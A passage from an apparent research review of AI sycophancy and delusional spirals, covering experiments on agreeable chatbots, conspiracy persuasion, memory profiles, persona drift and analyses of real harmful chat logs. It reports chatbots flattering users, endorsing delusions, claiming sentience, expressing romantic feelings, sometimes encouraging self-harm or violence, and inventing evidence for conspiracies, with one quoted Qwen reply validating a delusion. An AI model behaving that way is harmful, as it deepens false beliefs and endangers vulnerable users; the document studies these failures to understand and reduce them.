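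The 0.22 is only limited reassurance. Participants had formed their leanings moments earlier, about problems somebody else had set, and probably gave them up easily. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have a larger effect when a person's identity or ego is involved. Moving towards the middle is also not necessarily an improvement in tasks that depend on personal preference. Both chatbots made people more certain of their final choices. The more sycophantic one raised certainty more than the ordinary one but reduced errors less. That extra certainty is close to entrenchment, even though the choices did not become more extreme.

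### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Compared with | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot told to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | Much higher confidence, fewer discoveries | Similar to the ordinary chatbot |
| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets | No effect on attitudes | More extreme and more certain |
| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving reply | No separate test | More convinced of being right |
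| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Choices closer together | No significant effect on choices |

Differences in the comparison groups and the chatbots' instructions explain much of the conflict. An ordinary chatbot looks harmful compared with a source of random examples, but harmless or useful compared with no conversation about the topic. Neither experiment that made the second comparison found that an ordinary chatbot pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. The clearest evidence of harm comes from chatbots that researchers had told to agree, or from comparisons with chatbots that disagreed.

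The amount of independent information in the replies probably explains much of the rest. In the number puzzle, players could learn only from the examples, so if every example fitted their guess, nothing could correct it. A chatbot helping with a tax estimate can flatter the user and still do the arithmetic, but a chatbot advising on a quarrel has only one side's account to work from.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices, whereas the other experiments measured opinions and confidence, and a person may well feel surer without acting differently. This difference seems to explain less, because the two researchers also asked how confident people were that their initial leaning was correct, and the ordinary chatbot didn't drive the two sides apart on that measure either.

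The experiments are more consistent about which part of sycophancy changes minds. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts did more than validation to make attitudes extreme. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of the effect on choices, and flattery was the worst. In the number puzzle, players whose chatbot praised them did no worse than those with the ordinary chatbot. Removing a chatbot's compliments but not its one-sided evidence might therefore make it less pleasant without making it less misleading.

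### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are closer to the content of a delusional spiral than tax bills are. In a 2024 experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment in which the chatbot was labelled as either an AI or a human. It concludes that such chatbots work despite people knowing they are talking to an AI, not because of it.

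Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed almost all safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. These changes did not differ significantly in size, but more people moved at least 40 points towards disbelief (16%) than towards belief (7%).

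Ordinary GPT-4o did nearly as well in a second experiment. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and raised belief by 11.9 points. People rated the chatbot that promoted a theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments were stronger. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because participants had picked theories they already half believed, so the promoting chatbot was affirming their judgement.

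A third experiment told the chatbot to persuade people using only accurate information. Of its checkable claims in favour of conspiracy theories, 5.9% were plainly false, compared with 22.8% for GPT-4o without the instruction. The amount by which it raised belief fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while the amount by which it lowered belief hardly changed. This resembles the difference between inventing and factual bots in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. Invented claims accounted for most of the increase in belief, but mostly accurate claims, chosen to support one side, still increased belief in theories that were nearly all false.

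These chatbots argued for a fixed conclusion, whereas a sycophantic chatbot follows the user, and nobody in the experiments started out committed to a theory and looking for support. Still, the results show how far one short conversation can move someone. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99%, the level at which Chandra and colleagues call a spiral catastrophic. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

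That participant was an extreme case, but the correction also worked on average. In the first experiment it lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people less convinced than before hearing any arguments. Someone can evidently report near-certainty without having anything like a psychiatric delusion. It's unclear how long the induced beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them within the same session, as they were ethically bound to do. A user at home gets no such correction from the people who run the chatbot.

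### Do people prefer agreeable chatbots?

If people like being agreed with, companies have a reason to keep chatbots sycophantic, and users may seek out the ones most likely to mislead them. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated approving replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot that wrote them. Rathje and colleagues report that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order, and then pick one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen 54.6% of the time. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

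Conlon and Schwardmann got the opposite result, though the differences were all tiny. Their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help reconcile these findings because they tested four levels of agreeableness. They compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer to questions designed to test truthfulness, the objective version ended up correct 82% of the time, the default version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Then 200 people each used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether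 a four-day working week should be standard.

Participants liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, it scored 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26 for the ordinary model. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary model on respect, trust or satisfaction. Ordinary models may already be about as agreeable as most people want. That would explain why Cheng and Rathje found that people prefer a sycophantic chatbot to one that challenges them, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people don't want a more sycophantic one. Companies would then have a good commercial reason to keep sycophancy from falling below its current level, but little reason to increase it.

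People may not have been objecting to disagreement itself. The objective version's instructions also changed its tone, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of tone from that of disagreement. A chatbot that disagreed more warmly might have scored better. Participants also never chose between a true answer and a flattering one knowing which was which.

Participants' opinions moved in 36–39% of discussions with each version, but with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, though the test across all four versions narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they examined. In a separate study, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails they had written. The emails improved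 by similar amounts whichever version gave the feedback, so approval was again a poor guide to usefulness.

### What happens over several weeks?

Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks, whereas the average participant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment spent three minutes on each conversation. The entire number puzzle took a little over five minutes. Sessions this short can show that a chatbot's replies change opinions and which kind of reply changes them more, but not whether the changes last until the next day or add up over many conversations.

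These experiments also reveal little about rare outcomes. By OpenAI's estimate, 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about one person in a sample of 1,510. The average effect could therefore be zero, or even beneficial, while a few people are seriously harmed. Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether frequent users were more susceptible and found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than others did. But very few of the people who use AI at least weekly use a chatbot as Brooks did.

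Participants are also paid to talk to the chatbot, usually about a topic from a list, and they stop when the session ends. Someone in a delusional spiral has chosen the idea and keeps returning to it, often alone and at night. Researchers can't ethically recreate this because they would have to try to make a participant delusional.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest of these trials, which lasted three weeks. The 1,364 participants either had no AI conversations or talked every other day to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits. Among people with the sycophantic chatbot, certainty stayed flat or declined slightly, contrary to what we would expect if agreement steadily entrenched their views. They were no more certain than people with the neutral chatbot, though they were more certain than people with the challenging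 one. They also didn't rate themselves further above the average person, unlike the participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments.

Their attitude to other people did change. They felt increasingly understood by the chatbot and were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although on average they spent about as much time with others. In a separate experiment with 592 people, participants who had a single sycophantic conversation expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked it through enough.

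This could matter for spirals even though certainty did not rise, because a user who feels less need to consult other people will hear less evidence that might outweigh the chatbot's. However, the changes were small.

The trial is the best evidence so far against the idea that agreement alone makes ordinary users steadily more sure of themselves. It is weaker evidence about spirals, because participants could choose from 16 topics and may rarely have returned to the same belief. The chatbots also kept no memory of earlier conversations, so participants never built up the kind of history Brooks had with ChatGPT.

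## Does a long conversation make the model more agreeable?

A chat history like Brooks's can change a chatbot's replies without changing the model. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, are the same on turn 200 as on turn 1, but by turn 200 the context may hold 199 earlier messages from the user, 199 of the model's own replies and a memory profile.

### Claims in the context work as evidence

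Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that much of what looks like an attempt to please the user may be ordinary use of context. They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that a plausible wrong answer was right. The models often switched to the wrong answer, and did so more often when the claim came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. They also switched more often when the source was described as more accurate. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, although a model trying to please the user would be expected to switch less in that case. However, claims from the user had somewhat more influence than claims from an unidentified third party.

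They found that most models shifted their answers nearly as much when a user merely reported that a lookup tool had returned an answer as when the tool itself returned it. This bears directly on spirals, because Brooks's chat was full of such reports, of code running and encryption keys being cracked.

Citing sources doesn't always help a user persuade a model. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) measured how often models gave in to users who were wrong about medicine. Several fake sources raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08% when the user made the case in a single message, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when the exchange ran over several turns. Perhaps a fake source gives the model something definite to reject. Moving from a single message to several turns made a larger difference (1.99% to 8.69%) than the sources did in either case. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*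 (2026) similarly found that wrong opinions stated over several rounds overturned more known answers than an opinion stated once, in all three models tested. Both results come from exchanges far shorter than a conversation lasting weeks.

### Two weeks of students' chats

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested longer histories from real people. For about two weeks, 38 US college students asked a study chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally have asked a chatbot, all in one continuous conversation. The average student sent 90 queries and built up 34,416 tokens of history, or perhaps 25,000 words. Brooks's transcript was about forty times as long.

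The researchers then took ten posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They rewrote the posts as questions any student might ask, each ending with some version of "Was I wrong?", and gave them to five models. The models received either no history, a student's whole conversation, or a memory profile based on that conversation. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong.

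| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with conversation (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short summary of the student increased agreeableness far more than the conversation it came from. Some of that increase may be due to the accompanying instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues didn't test separately from the summary. They also had to create the summaries themselves, because companies don't offer their memory features through the API, so ChatGPT's real memory could have a larger or smaller effect. Llama's figures are especially uncertain because it produced gibberish with 38% of the students'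 conversations, and the researchers left those out.

What the models had learned about each student did not fully explain how often they agreed. In the two models the researchers checked, how accurately the model could describe a student's personality made no significant difference to how often it agreed. In three models, unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, with nothing personal in them, raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points. In MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests from this that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

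All of this concerns what Jain and colleagues call agreement sycophancy. They distinguish it from perspective sycophancy, in which the model presents information from the user's point of view, whether or not it endorses that view. To measure perspective sycophancy, they had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini propose policies on ten political topics, with and without a student's conversation history, and asked the student how closely each answer matched their own views. History alone made no significant difference. But when the model could describe a student's politics very accurately, students rated its answers a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, than when it could infer nothing about their politics.

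When the topic is tax policy, it may be harmless or even welcome for the model to pick up the user's perspective. But if the user is in a delusional spiral and thinks a security agency is watching him, a reply from that perspective can help him plan around the supposed surveillance without stating that it exists.

### Memory profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled test of personalisation on 14 models. They generated 3,298 messages from invented users, all designed to invite sycophantic agreement, and varied only what came before each message. A one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, though by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference.

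Conversations had smaller effects. A 32,000-token conversation with one of the invented users raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when a different user was now asking. The same amount of maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. Adding technical talk between the profile and the message made the models less agreeable than the profile alone did, with a rate only 2.4 points above the level with no context.

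These increases are much smaller than the 16 to 45 points in Jain and colleagues' study. The two teams used different questions and definitions, and a reply that avoids blaming someone is easier to produce than one that endorses a false claim. Both teams found that a short description of the user usually had more influence than thousands of words of conversation.

Memory software stores facts from past chats and retrieves those that seem relevant to a new question. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems, using 400 questions to measure sycophancy. Some questions contained factual errors related to the user's interests, some invited the model to take the user's side in a moral dispute, and some referred to events that had never happened. Scores ran from 0 for complete sycophancy to 100 for complete resistance. On factual errors, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory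 and between 38 and 44 with it, and Qwen3-32B fell from 92 to between 52 and 60. Scores dropped similarly on the moral disputes. On the invented events, some models scored low even without memory software. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 without it and 14 to 17 with it.

Hu and colleagues also looked at attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its context when computing an answer. The models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention per token as the user's question. This fits the idea that memories reduce the question's influence, but attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer. The questions were also built around each user's profile to elicit sycophancy, so ordinary questions would probably produce smaller drops.

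### Length or content?

Long chats usually differ from short ones in content as well as length. Prasad, in *The Behavioral Ratchet*, tried to separate the two effects with 80,433 trials on six models. Filling the context made the small models more sycophantic, but models with 24 billion parameters or more stayed about the same. The kind of filler mattered in all six. A history full of agreement produced roughly twice as much sycophancy as one full of corrections.

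If models continue the pattern already in a conversation, caution should persist too, and sometimes it does. In one simulated conversation in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a model told the user that it was an AI and not his soulmate, and gave him contact details for professional help. It kept offering help as his delusion grew, and by the twelfth turn it was telling him to call emergency services immediately.

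Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who was slowly becoming psychotic. By day 10, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were consistently treating the messages as signs of illness. GPT-4o took until day 25. Six models never became consistent, and four of those never treated the messages as signs of illness at all. The other eleven eventually did, presumably because the later messages were more alarming. This is evidence against a general rule that models get worse as a chat goes on.

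The history in real delusional conversations is much less helpful. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers took extracts of about 20 messages and had newer models write the next reply at each point. For GPT-5.4, they also restored hundreds of messages from before the extract. With 350 more messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of replies where a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

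Moore and colleagues then adjusted for how often earlier replies in the chat had shown the same behaviour. Each extra 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, by about 4 points, and relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings, by about 6. The effect on what they classed as sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero. However, that category covered things like telling users that their ideas had grand significance, and endorsing a delusion was counted separately, so the result is only partly reassuring.

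Length may matter even in a large model. But the adjustment covered only one kind of content, and a user's growing distress or intimacy with the chatbot could explain some of the remaining effect. Only long chats had 350 earlier messages, and those may have been the worst cases. GPT-5.4 was also continuing conversations in which GPT-4o had written most of the replies, so it might never have produced such a history by itself.

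A model's position can also change well before a conversation becomes long. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model only argued for its own position, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds. The actions the models chose in related tasks kept shifting as the exchange went on.

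Grok 4 also changed its answer on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts on the topic, although models that did their own research changed much less. None of this is necessarily sycophancy, since a good argument should change some answers, and Geng and colleagues chose moral and safety questions on which models often disagree. But a persistent user may need fewer than 200 turns to change a model's answers.

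### Persona drift

A chatbot can also drift out of its assistant character during a conversation, because a base model can write in almost anyone's voice and later training only teaches it to favour the assistant's.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift inside three open models: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, asked it the same 240 questions in every role, and recorded its internal activity as it answered. The activity at one layer of a model is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The researchers averaged these points over all the answers in a role to get one point for that role. They then subtracted the average of the role points from the point for the model answering as itself. This gave them a direction from role-play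 towards the assistant, which they call the Assistant Axis. The further a reply's activity lies along it, the more assistant-like the model is at that moment.

When the researchers looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, they found a similar one in all three models, so the axis isn't just a product of how they defined it. Pushing a model's activity away from the assistant end of the axis made it more likely to claim a human past or a name of its own, and pushing it further often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

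They then had simulated users talk to each model for up to 15 turns. Coding and writing help kept the models close to the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI consciousness moved them away from it. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model stop hedging and describe what it was like to be an AI had the same effect. Technical conversation may hold a model in its assistant role, which would explain the small drop in sycophancy that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found after such conversation.

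Drift did not build up simply because a conversation was long. The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Practical questions could bring it back. After Qwen accepted the role of a dealer in inside information, it returned to its normal range while explaining how a hobby trader might research investments, and then refused half the time when asked about a fake passport. In a spiral, though, the conversation also shapes what the user writes. If each reply prompts another message about awakening or destiny, those messages can keep the model far from its usual character even if drift doesn't build up by itself.

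In one of the researchers' test conversations, someone playing a user pressed Qwen about whether it was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but the user insisted that something more was happening and later mentioned that relatives were worried. By then Qwen's activity had moved far from the assistant end, and it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". It then called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind.

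Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages from this conversation with activation capping, which stops the model's activity from falling below a set level on the axis. If the minimum is 5, for example, the software adds 2 in the assistant direction when a layer's activity scores 3 and changes nothing when it scores 7. They set the minimum near the assistant's typical score and applied it at eight of Qwen's 64 layers. This time, Qwen discussed AI consciousness with appropriate caution and encouraged healthier behaviour. In a larger test on Qwen and Llama, using prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four standard tests of ability.

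The replay is good evidence that drift contributed to Qwen's replies, because the user's words stayed the same and only the model's internal activity changed. But it is a single conversation with a simulated deluded user, and a real user might have argued with the more cautious answers. Capping also holds a model to its default character, so it helps only if that character is sound. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered people without any drift.

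### Where conversations settle

Some long conversations end up similar whatever their topic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, and removed the part due to the topic. Debates between two copies of the same model began close together and finished in a region characteristic of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. This happened even when the copies had no side to defend.

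In debates between different models, Claude Haiku changed little and shifted its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A user with a strong obsession might likewise influence one model much more than another.

The best-known attractor is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in 2025. More than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. Each copy may have replied with slightly more enthusiasm than the other had shown. If every message were 5% more enthusiastic than the last, the fortieth would be almost seven times as enthusiastic as the first, although no single reply would look very different from the one before. A spiral between a person and a chatbot has a similar feedback loop, but people get bored, go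 to work and talk to other people. Conversations between models therefore can't establish that conversations with people settle in the same way.

### A trained sensitivity to context

A chatbot has to respond to its context to accept a correction or remember what the user asked for, but Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that this ability is hard to separate from sycophancy. In two small open models, they set 1,000 of the billions of parameters to zero, choosing ones that contributed to giving in to users. The models became less sycophantic, but also less likely to accept correct answers from reliable sources. Larger models showed a similar trade-off. Claude Opus 5 adopted a suggested answer 21% of the time when it came from a user and 27% of the time when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Half of the credible source's suggestions were correct,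 so some of Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy was a failure to accept correct answers.

The harm still needs a conversation to trigger it. A model that readily builds on whatever is in its context is useful for fixing a spreadsheet but dangerous to someone who has just told it that he is being followed. In this sense, profile effects and persona drift are interaction effects, but their size depends heavily on the model. With no history, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested, at 30%. With a memory profile, its rate rose to about 75%, while GPT 5.1, given profiles of the same students, stayed near 41%. Anyone choosing between the two based on fresh conversations would have picked Gemini, which became far more agreeable in use.

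The company's software also determines what goes into the context. A user who doubts his discovery may open a new chat to get an independent opinion, as Brooks did with Gemini. If the new chat is in the same product and memory is on, its context may already include a summary of the discovery.

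## In real delusional conversations, who influences whom?

Psychiatrists have long known of *folie à deux*, a condition in which two people share a delusion and each strengthens it in the other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that a chatbot can take the place of the second person. On their account, the danger comes from the combination of the chatbot's tendencies and the person's, and neither would produce it alone.

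Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he suspects his colleagues are shutting him out. The chatbot has learned to be agreeable and to fit its replies to the conversation, so it treats the suspicion as reasonable. He takes the reply as outside confirmation because it is fluent, confident and apparently impartial, and because people tend to give extra weight to evidence for what they already believe. His next message states the suspicion more firmly, and the chatbot's next reply builds on a conversation in which the exclusion is closer to an established fact. Dohnány and colleagues call this bidirectional belief amplification. They expect it to affect most users only slightly, and to be most dangerous for people with psychosis, who often form confident beliefs on little evidence, and for isolated people.

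They tested the idea in a simulation. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an employee whose team had not invited him to lunch, and another played the chatbot he told about it. The employees began with different levels of paranoia. Each chatbot had one of six characters, ranging from one that encouraged paranoia to one that asked questions. The researchers ran 300 conversations of ten turns each and had a third copy of the model rate the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

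Paranoia in each side's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message, even after the researchers controlled for that speaker's own previous level. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user, so a one-unit difference in paranoia in the chatbot's message went with a difference of about 0.37 units in the user's next message.

Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking, and some of the chatbots were also instructed to encourage paranoia. Evidence about people has to come from logs of real delusional conversations.

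### The logs of 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had already investigated. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, could not be parsed, or showed no sign of delusion. Because of that last exclusion, the data can show what happens during a spiral but not how often heavy use leads to one.

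The logged conversations vary widely in length, with a median of 14 messages and a maximum of 5,067. One person supplied 31% of the messages, and two people together supplied almost half. Of the messages whose model is known, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o and 12% from chats with GPT-5. About half of the participants developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half became absorbed in the idea that the AI was sentient. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

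The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and listed 28 behaviours to look for. Because there were too many messages to label by hand, Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each one together with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how clearly it showed each behaviour. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most behaviours, and 9 for those involving harm and a few others.

The researchers checked the labels against the majority view of three human readers on 560 messages, 20 for each behaviour. The percentages below are averages across the 19 people, so the longest logs don't dominate them.

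| What the message does | Share of messages | Matches that human readers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
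| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

Gemini's labels agreed with the human majority on 78% of the messages, and nearly all its errors were false positives. The human readers confirmed only 183 of its 299 matches, and it missed only eight. Most of the true rates are therefore probably lower than those in the table, and the rate for grand significance could easily be half the published figure or less. The figure for claims of sentience is the most reliable. Chatbots made such claims repeatedly in all but one of the logs.

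Moore and colleagues report at least one marker of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages (elsewhere in the paper, they say more than 80%). This figure is hard to interpret because the markers include restating what the user has just said, which a good tutor also does, and encouragement, whether or not the user deserved it. The researchers also didn't label ordinary users' chats for comparison.

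After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages as it was on average across all the logs, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Those logs include ordinary conversations, such as requests for career advice. Because romantic messages cluster in certain conversations, the first ratio would be high even if neither side were influencing the other at that moment.

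The replies to users in crisis were inconsistent. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, though the latter figure is 17% elsewhere in the paper. The researchers checked all the users' messages by hand, but not all the replies. When they sampled the replies that Gemini had marked as encouraging self-harm or violence, human readers confirmed only three in ten of each, so the rates of encouragement are probably too high.

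Messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, were associated with conversations more than twice as long as other messages were. The chatbot's claims of sentience were associated with conversations more than 50% longer. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages might keep people talking, but that they could equally result from heavy use.

The method can't distinguish a declaration of love that prolonged a chat from one that was written only because the chat had already gone on for 800 messages. For each message, the researchers predicted how many more would follow, adjusting for how far through the conversation it came. But halfway through any conversation, the number of messages still to come is half the total, so the calculation in effect compares the lengths of whole conversations.

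### Four paths of influence

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages to estimate who influenced whom. They worked with nearly the same data, 390,447 messages from 19 people, and classified each message only by whether it endorsed a delusion. They found that 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages did.

The approach comes from the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if it helps predict the second beyond what the second's own past predicts. If a chatbot merely echoes a delusion that is developing in the user anyway, its messages should not help predict what the user will write next once we account for what the user has already written.

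There are four paths along which a delusional message could make later ones more likely: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. Mehta and colleagues' equations keep a running total for each path:

1. Every total starts at zero in a new conversation.
2. A message that endorses a delusion adds 1 to the totals on the two paths leading from its sender.
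3. Each time the speaker at the receiving end of a path writes a message, that path's total first shrinks by a fixed proportion. If z is the old total, u the number of new delusional messages and λ the rate of decay, the new total is e^(−λ) × (z + u).
4. The total, multiplied by the strength of the path, is added to the log-odds that the new message endorses a delusion. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

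The chance that a user's message is delusional depends on the user's baseline, the total influence of the chatbot's earlier messages and the total influence of the user's own. The chance for a chatbot's message is calculated the same way, using the paths from the user to the chatbot and from the chatbot to itself. Baselines and path strengths can differ from person to person, but each path's rate of decay is the same for everyone.

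To test whether the chatbot affects the user, the researchers fitted the equations with and without the path from chatbot to user. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable each version makes the messages people wrote, was −128,699 with the path and −130,193 without it. Twice the difference is 2,988. If the chatbot had no effect on the user, this number would exceed 8 only about one time in twenty.

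The chatbot's messages clearly help to predict the user's, but only slightly. Across about 181,000 user messages, including them raises the predicted probability of what the user actually did by less than 1% on average. A gain this small is easy to detect in a data set of this size.

### How strong and how lasting

The half-life in this table is the number of the recipient's turns it takes for a message's influence to fall by half. The fourth column is calculated from the published strengths and decay rates.

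| Path | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Odds of delusion in the next message | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | 1.09 |

The user's effect on the chatbot starts out much stronger than the chatbot's effect on the user, but it fades faster. After t turns, the user's effect is 5.68 × e^(−1.51t) and the chatbot's is 1.25 × e^(−0.86t). The two are equal when e^(0.65t) = 5.68 / 1.25, which happens at about 2.3 turns, and after that the chatbot's effect is larger.

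Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, and that chatbots have a more lasting influence on users. This is correct, but both effects are small by the time the chatbot's becomes the larger one. After the decay that applies even before the first reply, the user's message adds about 1.25 to the log-odds of the chatbot's next message, and the chatbot's adds 0.53 to the user's. One turn later the figures are 0.28 and 0.22, and by the third turn 0.06 and 0.09.

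For a typical participant in a conversation with nothing delusional in it so far, the chatbot has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion in its next message. If the user has just endorsed one, that chance rises to 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot raises the user's chance of endorsing one from about 5% to 8%.

In these logs, a single delusional message from the user still has a larger total effect on the chatbot over all later turns (1.61) than one from the chatbot has on the user (0.92). But the averages in the table's last column are higher for the chatbot's influence on the user (0.38) than for the user's influence on the chatbot (0.24), mainly because the chatbots produced about twice as many delusional messages.

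Studies of ordinary conversations have found a similar difference in timing. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes an analysis by Chen and colleagues of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o. The chatbot adapted its language to the user's first message, while users adapted to the chatbot's gradually. In a separate set of 8,011 conversations with people from 75 countries, chatbots also adapted to users more than users did to chatbots. Both studies measured wording, and users can pick up a chatbot's phrases without adopting its opinions.

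### The chatbot's influence on itself

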